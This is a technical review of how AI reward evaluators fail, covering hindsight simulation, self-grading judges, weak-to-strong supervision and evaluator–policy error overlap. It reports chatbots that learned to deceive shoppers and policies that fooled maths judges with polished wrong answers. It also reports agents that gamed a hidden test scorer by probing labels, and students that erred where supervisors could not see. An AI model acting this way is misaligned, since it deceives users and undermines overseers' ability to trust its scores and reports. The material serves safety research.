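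Nobody can list a person's features exactly, so Lang and Forré also study a looser condition. A belief model *covers* the true one if it can express every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large pre-trained networks, whose internal features might translate into human ones through a linear map. The work is theoretical, and it doesn't avoid the translation problem. Once developers know how much the person dislikes faults, they still need to know how likely plan A is to contain a hidden fault, and that information is inside the policy.

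### Errors in the world model

The policy's predictions can be wrong too. If $P_M(o)$ is the probability that its world model gives to an outcome, the prediction error in the score becomes

$$\sum_o \left[P_M(o) - P(o)\right] V_E(o)$$

The prediction error of the policy's world model should usually be smaller than the evaluator's own. But the policy uses the resulting scores to choose among plans, so the optimizer's curse applies again, and the policy will tend to choose plans whose results its world model overrates.

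Suppose the policy considers many versions of the quick weld, all with a 90% chance of hiding a fault. The world model predicts this correctly for 99 versions in 100, but for the remaining one it predicts a 5% chance. That version scores 4.25, higher than the new beam. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 40% with 50 versions and 95% with 300.

Unlike the evaluator's mistakes, mistakes like this also hinder the policy. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who takes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. A policy trying to build a sound bridge is worse off if it underestimates the chance of a fault, and when the bridge fails, it can use the failure to correct its world model. A frozen human model doesn't change after a mistake. Errors in the world model are therefore probably less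 dangerous than errors in the valuation, at least when the results appear soon enough to learn from.

This changes if training rewards the policy for a score that depends on its own predictions. Training can then raise the score by making the predictions more optimistic, without improving the plans. Moving the predicted chance of a fault from 90% to 12% is enough to make plan A win. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a belief-based agent that ignores future changes has no incentive to influence its predictive model. But their result covers only the actions such an agent would choose, so it doesn't rule out gradient descent changing the predictions directly.

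Developers can prevent this by training the world model only to predict accurately, as in Demski's scheme. They could also compute the scores with a frozen copy of the world model, but a policy that keeps learning will eventually know more than the frozen copy, and the capability gap will return in the predictions.

### Simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a practical version of the proposal. They observe that people who rate an AI's advice are usually predicting how well it will turn out, and that the advice itself can influence the prediction. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. What the AI told the user must affect the simulation only through what the user then does. If the simulator is a language model, this can mean leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

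In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. Only the chatbot can see their features. Buying nothing is worth 0 and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement is worth −1. A suitable product is worth up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable option. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and also simulated the outcomes. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained with reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

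| When the customer gives the rating | Satisfaction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers by misleading them. In one example, it said that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none had it.

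The last row is closest to the proposal discussed here, because the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model predicted the outcomes. Its predictions were less accurate than the larger model's, but most of the benefit remained.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, using a different chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both versions, rating the one trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. Once the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average was 2.65 for the first version and 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on buyers who chose to return their product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

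The effects also spread beyond shopping. On questions about whether an answer contained made-up information, training on immediate ratings lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57% to 50%. After training with hindsight, its accuracy was 58%.

These results are good evidence that removing prediction errors can help a great deal, but the task is an easy case for the method. The outcome is whether a product has a certain feature, which can be described in plain words, and everyone agrees that a television without the required resolution is a bad purchase, so neither the translation problem nor plan C's kind of error can arise. The researchers also used the simulated outcomes in preference data they collected before training, so training could not make the simulator's predictions more optimistic.

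Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation give the AI no incentive to deceive, because they don't depend on what it says to the user. This seems right about deception, but the AI's advice still affects what the user buys. If the simulator consistently overrates one product, training will favour advice that leads people to buy it, so a chatbot that sounds honest could still learn to recommend the wrong product.

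Hindsight also has to extend far enough to include the harm. If each step into the future counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the rewards span a range of $w$, then stopping the simulation after $N$ steps can change the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\, w}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is about 6.3 after 10 steps and only 0.09 after 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is still about 120 after 50 steps. A week of simulated hindsight is enough to evaluate a television but tells us little about a bridge. The formula covers only what happens after the simulation ends, so it doesn't account for mistakes within the simulation.

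### Policies that judge their own work

A developer could let the policy judge outcomes as well as predict them. If a copy of the policy grades its answers, there's no capability gap, because the evaluator is as capable as the policy. But the two share their mistakes, so a policy that adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41 may well get 31 again when it checks.

Wang's maths experiments include a close approximation of this setup. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy started from a Qwen2.5 base model, and one of its judges was the instruction-tuned version of the same model. That judge solved 60.5% of the held-out problems, and the policy solved 61%. The table shows how the policy's answers to the held-out problems changed over 150 training steps with this judge, with two larger judges from the same family, and with the answer key.

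| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

The judge that matched the policy in size and ability was the worst of the three. By the end it accepted almost everything, while the policy got fewer problems right than before training. With the larger judges, acceptance still rose but accuracy stayed roughly flat. Wang cites a 2026 result by Zhou that shows the same pattern when the model's reasoning was suppressed. The judge accepted more answers, but no more of them were correct. Wang's judges all stayed frozen while the policy trained, so none of them was the policy itself. If the judge were the network being trained, its standards could also drift, because accepting more answers would raise the reward too.

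Self-grading can still make a policy more consistent. In four combinations of policy and judge that Wang examined after 50 training steps, the policy's random samples had become much more accurate, while its most likely answers had barely improved. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 percentage points on random samples but only 3.5 points on its most likely answers, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answer more often. A judge with no more knowledge than the policy could plausibly provide this benefit, but it can't identify which of the policy's most likely answers are wrong.

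## What weak-to-strong supervision does and does not show

In supervised training, a strong model often ends up better at a task than the weaker model whose flawed labels it was trained on. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*. It suggests an optimistic reply to the objection about the capability gap, that a weak human model might safely guide a strong policy too.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

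*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, started this line of research. To study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, it puts a small language model in the person's place. The small model first learns a task from correct labels. It then labels new examples, and a much larger model, the *student*, trains on those labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

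The main measure is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

$$\text{recovered gap} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the fraction of the gap recovered is 15/30, or one half. A fraction of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

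Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task with models from the GPT-4 family. Pre-training the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as pre-training the smallest.

| Task | Recovered gap | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
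| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Changes little |

The results are worst on the third task, ordinary reward modelling, which is the task closest to building a human model. Burns and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

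Simple changes to the training helped a lot on some tasks. One was to reward the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovered gap on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another was to go through models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next. This helped in chess, made little difference on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling. (In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues modelled, extra steps often hurt because one lost game ruins the whole chain. Here a poor step only makes the next set of labels worse.)

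For reward modelling, the most useful change was first training the student on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without preference labels, which raised the recovered share of the gap by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought that share to between 30 and 40%. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer who relies on weak labels doesn't have.

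### Why the student can do better

A large pre-trained model already represents much of what it needs for these tasks. For example, a model that can write a complicated program probably also represents whether the program does what the user asked. So the labels only have to indicate which of the many things it represents matters for the task, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that.

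The supervisor's mistakes are also hard to copy. They come from a small model's particular limitations, and a large model doesn't already have a concept of what a small model would get wrong. In the experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though all were trained to imitate the supervisor and the larger ones had more capacity to do it.

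This protection doesn't last. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before one full pass through the training data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should imitate its supervisor perfectly, so none of the gap would be recovered. In a related result, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in a statistical model of the problem, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer, however many labels there are.

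Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the student's gain mathematically. Let $d(f, g)$ be the average squared difference between the scores that $f$ and $g$ give to the same examples. They prove that

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{supervisor})$$

The last term is the *misfit*, which measures how much the student's predictions differ from the labels it trained on. The student's error is therefore smaller than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

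The student removes only the supervisor's errors that it can't express. Suppose that two solutions are both worth 4 points and that the supervisor scores them 6 and 4. The student represents them as equivalent, so it has to give both the same score, and 5 fits the labels best. The supervisor's average squared error is 2, the student's is 1 and the misfit is 1, so the two sides of the formula are equal. If the supervisor instead scores both solutions 6, the student learns 6, the misfit is zero and the student is no more accurate than the supervisor.

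The proof treats the student as the function closest to the supervisor's labels within the set of functions it can learn. If this set is convex and contains the true function, a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality. The set is convex when training adjusts only the network's last linear layer, but it need not be when training adjusts the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result from numerical scores to classification.

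Of two equally accurate supervisors, the better one is therefore the one that is harder for the student to imitate. But a large misfit is a good sign only if the student can learn the truth, because a student that can't represent the task at all will also disagree with its supervisor.

### Fixed labels and optimized scores

In all these experiments, the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples before the student starts training, so nothing the student learns can add to the supervisor's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that the evaluator scores, and it gets more reward for the ones the evaluator overrates. Training can therefore lead the policy to write more of those answers, so a mistake the evaluator rarely made at first can become its most common.

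Suppose a policy attempts 1,000 maths problems and a judge accepts or rejects each solution. The judge accepts all 600 correct solutions and rejects 390 that are wrong in clumsy ways. It also accepts the remaining 10, which are wrong but polished enough to convince it. The judge is therefore right about 99% of the solutions.

At worst, a student that learns to grade from these verdicts copies them all and misgrades 1% of the solutions. But if the policy trains with the judge's verdicts as its reward, then on the 400 problems it can't solve, clumsy solutions get no reward and polished ones get full reward, so polished solutions become more common.

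| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 600 | 600 |
| Clumsy wrong solutions | 390 | 0 |
| Polished wrong solutions | 10 | 400 |
| Solutions the judge accepts | 61% | 100% |
| Verdicts that are right | 99% | 60% |

The judge would give each of these solutions the same verdict as before, so its accuracy falls only because the policy has changed what it writes. If the judge also scored polished solutions slightly higher than correct ones, training would reward the policy for giving up its correct solutions too.

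The formula from Charikar and colleagues can't rule this out, because it averages over one fixed collection of examples. In the table, the judge's average squared error rises from 0.01 on the first collection to 0.4 on the second, and a bound that held for the first doesn't apply to the second.

Weak-to-strong gains also occur in systems that act instead of only classifying. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), strong models learned from a weaker model's attempts at tasks in simulated environments, such as online shopping, and consistently outperformed it. Arranging the attempts as a tree and searching it for the best combination of steps improved the results further. But the recorded attempts served as fixed labels, and the strong models did not learn from a weak judge's scores for their own new attempts.

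So the maths experiments in which policies learned to fool a judge don't contradict the results of Burns and colleagues. The same weak model could be a helpful supervisor when it labels a fixed dataset but easy to fool when a policy is trained with its verdicts as the reward.

### Training a strong evaluator on weak labels

One version of the optimistic reply still holds despite this distinction. Developers could use the weak labels to train a strong *evaluator*, then train the policy against that evaluator. The labels stay fixed while the evaluator learns, so weak-to-strong generalization can occur. The finished evaluator can also be as large as the policy, which removes most of the capability gap. Burns and colleagues hope to build superhuman reward models this way, but they didn't test the second stage, and they list as an open problem whether such a reward model would remain reliable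 when a policy trains against it.

If this succeeds, the evaluator judges the work itself instead of predicting how labellers would judge it, so it could be more accurate than human labels would otherwise allow.

However, a student may be more likely to copy human errors than a small model's errors. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they already have a concept of what people would think and say. A student trained on the tired teacher's marks might easily learn to predict the teacher. Burns and colleagues list this as one of two main reasons their results may be too optimistic. The other is that pre-training text already contains people's answers to many of the tasks, but no superhuman ones. They partly tested the second concern with image models, and found that a student that had seen no labels in pre-training still did much better than its weak supervisor.

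The recovered gap also measures only how many of the supervisor's errors the student corrects, while for a policy in training it matters which errors remain. Suppose the judge in the last example also misjudges 100 other solutions at random, so that it is right about 89% of them overall. A student that corrects the 100 scattered mistakes but copies the 10 about polished solutions is right about 99%, and its recovered gap is 10/11, or 91%. Yet a policy trained against this student can still answer its 400 unsolved problems with polished nonsense. A second student that corrects the 10 and copies the 100 has a recovered gap of only 9%, but its errors have no pattern for the policy to exploit.

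Students seem more likely to resemble the first of these. In early tests by Burns and colleagues, students did better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. An error that follows a simple pattern, such as giving extra credit for mentioning goblins, is easy for a student to copy and probably also easy for a policy to find.

#### How far the evaluator's accuracy carries over

A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, so its evaluator has to stay accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested this by training reward models of 8 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 1.7 billion, then trying the reward models on other datasets about the same general quality, such as helpfulness.

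Students that looked successful on familiar data often lost their advantage elsewhere. One beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. In a second case, the recovered gap on familiar data was 1,537.5%, and on a different dataset the student did slightly worse than its supervisor. (Such percentages arise when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 80.0, the ceiling 80.1 and the student 81.5, the recovered gap is 1,500%.)

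Le and colleagues got better results by penalizing the student when its internal representations moved far from those of the original pre-trained model. In one comparison, this raised the student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But one student trained this way scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on new data. No policy was trained against any of these reward models. That would probably be a harder test than a new dataset, because a policy gets more reward by exploiting a reward model's errors, and a new dataset isn't designed to expose them.

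*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, made the share of the gap recovered the target of optimization. Nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The student's task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents reached 97% in another five days, for about $18,000.

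The agents also exploited the scoring. They could submit predictions for a hidden test set as often as they liked, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On a set of programming tasks, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Only the agents had a reason to look for flaws in the scoring, because they worked for a score while the students whose training they designed learned from fixed labels.

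Some of the progress was real, since the best method also worked on maths and programming datasets that the agents hadn't developed it for. But when the researchers applied another of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be due to chance.

#### Using the trained evaluator as a reward

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did carry out the second stage and trained a policy against such an evaluator. They went further than weak labels and used no labels from outside the model. A pre-trained model labels its own training data, and an algorithm searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

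$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - I$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the others, $I$ counts contradictions among the labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Labels that all follow one familiar concept, such as correct arithmetic, are easy to predict from each other. The penalty for contradictions excludes trivial solutions such as labelling everything "true". The search starts from a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time.

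A model trained on these labels judged comparisons of chat answers correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on people's labels. When the task was to guess which of two blog posts was written by a man, people were right 60% of the time. The method was right 80% of the time, about as often as a model trained on the correct answers.

The researchers then had the pre-trained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant against a reward model built from Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average. The first learned faster and was better at chat and safety, but worse at maths and programming.

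This is the best evidence that an evaluator can be useful as a reward without reliable human labels. But unlike in the situation the objection describes, the evaluator and the policy came from the same model, so there was hardly any capability gap between them. The reference score came from another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, which may share some of their blind spots. The comparison also shows only which reward model trained the better assistant over a fixed period, not how long either would withstand further optimization.

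The method can find only concepts that the model already represents strongly. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A human model is supposed to capture what particular people want, and some of their preferences may be just as arbitrary. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

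*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to moral judgments in a smaller experiment. It generates labels for 4,000 examples, trains a reward model based on Mistral, and uses that model for 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. It compares the resulting policy with one trained on human supervision and concludes that the approach can improve a model's alignment without additional human labels.

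### Harm where the supervisor can't see it

The student in a weak-to-strong experiment is usually trained only to fit a weak model's labels. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) added a conflicting goal. The weak model's labels taught the student to prefer harmless answers, but the student also either received extra reward for harmful choices or trained on examples that favoured helpfulness over harmlessness. Yang and colleagues expected this conflict to make the student worse at choosing harmless answers, and wanted to know in which cases it would get worse.

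A model counts as knowing the answer to a case if training on correct labels made it at least 75% confident in that answer. The conflicting goal turns some right answers into wrong ones, and the *deception score* is the share of these errors that fall on cases the student knows and the supervisor doesn't. If 30 out of 100 errors are of this kind, the score is 0.3. In the reward-modelling experiments, scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. Scores rose as the student became stronger and fell as the supervisor became stronger.

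The objection predicts this pattern. Part of it is automatic, because with a stronger student there are more cases where only the student has the relevant knowledge, so more of any damage will fall in those cases. But in the setting Yang and colleagues examined in detail, the deception score grew faster than the number of such cases. They think stronger students may detect gaps in their supervisors' knowledge and exploit them.

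Differences in the supervisor's confidence may be enough to explain the deception, without the student detecting anything about its supervisor. A supervisor might label a case harmless with 95% confidence when the case is within its knowledge, and with 55% confidence when it isn't. A much smaller push from the second goal will reverse the 55% label than the 95% one. This would also explain why the deception score didn't improve when Yang and colleagues tried a countermeasure, training the student only on correct, confident labels. With those labels, nothing in the training opposes the second goal on cases outside the supervisor's knowledge.

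Under either explanation, the damage tends to occur where the supervisor is least able to notice it. Adding a model of intermediate strength between supervisor and student reduced the problem somewhat. The experiment does not test the objection itself, because the researchers supplied the conflicting goal and the students learned from fixed datasets. Yang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work.

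### Models that make the same mistakes

Training a strong evaluator narrows the capability gap, but it may also give the evaluator and the policy the same blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Their measure builds on an earlier one,

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

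where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The correction is necessary because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Goel and colleagues also take into account which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

Researchers compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions, always pairing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

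They also found that LLM judges favour models that resemble them. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges still favoured similar models after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

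To see how this could affect a reward, suppose a policy answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and two evaluators each accept an answer when it matches their own. The first evaluator is also 90% accurate, but its mistakes overlap with the policy's, with $k = 0.5$. The second is only 80% accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the policy's.

| | 90% accurate, similar mistakes | 80% accurate, unrelated mistakes |
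|---|---|---|
| Correct answers it accepts | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong answers it accepts | 55% | 20% |
| Extra reward for a correct answer | 40 points | 60 points |

The weaker evaluator gives the policy a stronger incentive to be correct. Closing the capability gap by building the evaluator from the same model as the policy could therefore make the reward worse. This may partly explain why the maths judge that matched its policy in size and family did so badly in Wang's experiments, although it was also less accurate than the larger judges.

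A student's similarity to its supervisor also limits what it can learn. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found a correlation of −0.85 between how similar the two models' mistakes were on a task and how much the student gained. The correlation was −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Some of the gain came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. The supervisors had fewer parameters than the students, but they had trained on the tasks and started out about four points more accurate, so the "weak" model in a weak-to-strong experiment can be the one that is better at the task.

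People may help AI systems in the same way, by knowing different things. In an earlier study of AI assistance, people who could question a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. Much of the benefit could have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. People can add less in this way as models learn more of what people know.

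The findings of Goel and colleagues are correlations from multiple-choice tests, so they don't show that making an evaluator less similar to the policy would make it harder to exploit. Even if the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the policy's at the start, they may not stay unrelated, because training the policy against the evaluator favours the mistakes the evaluator accepts.
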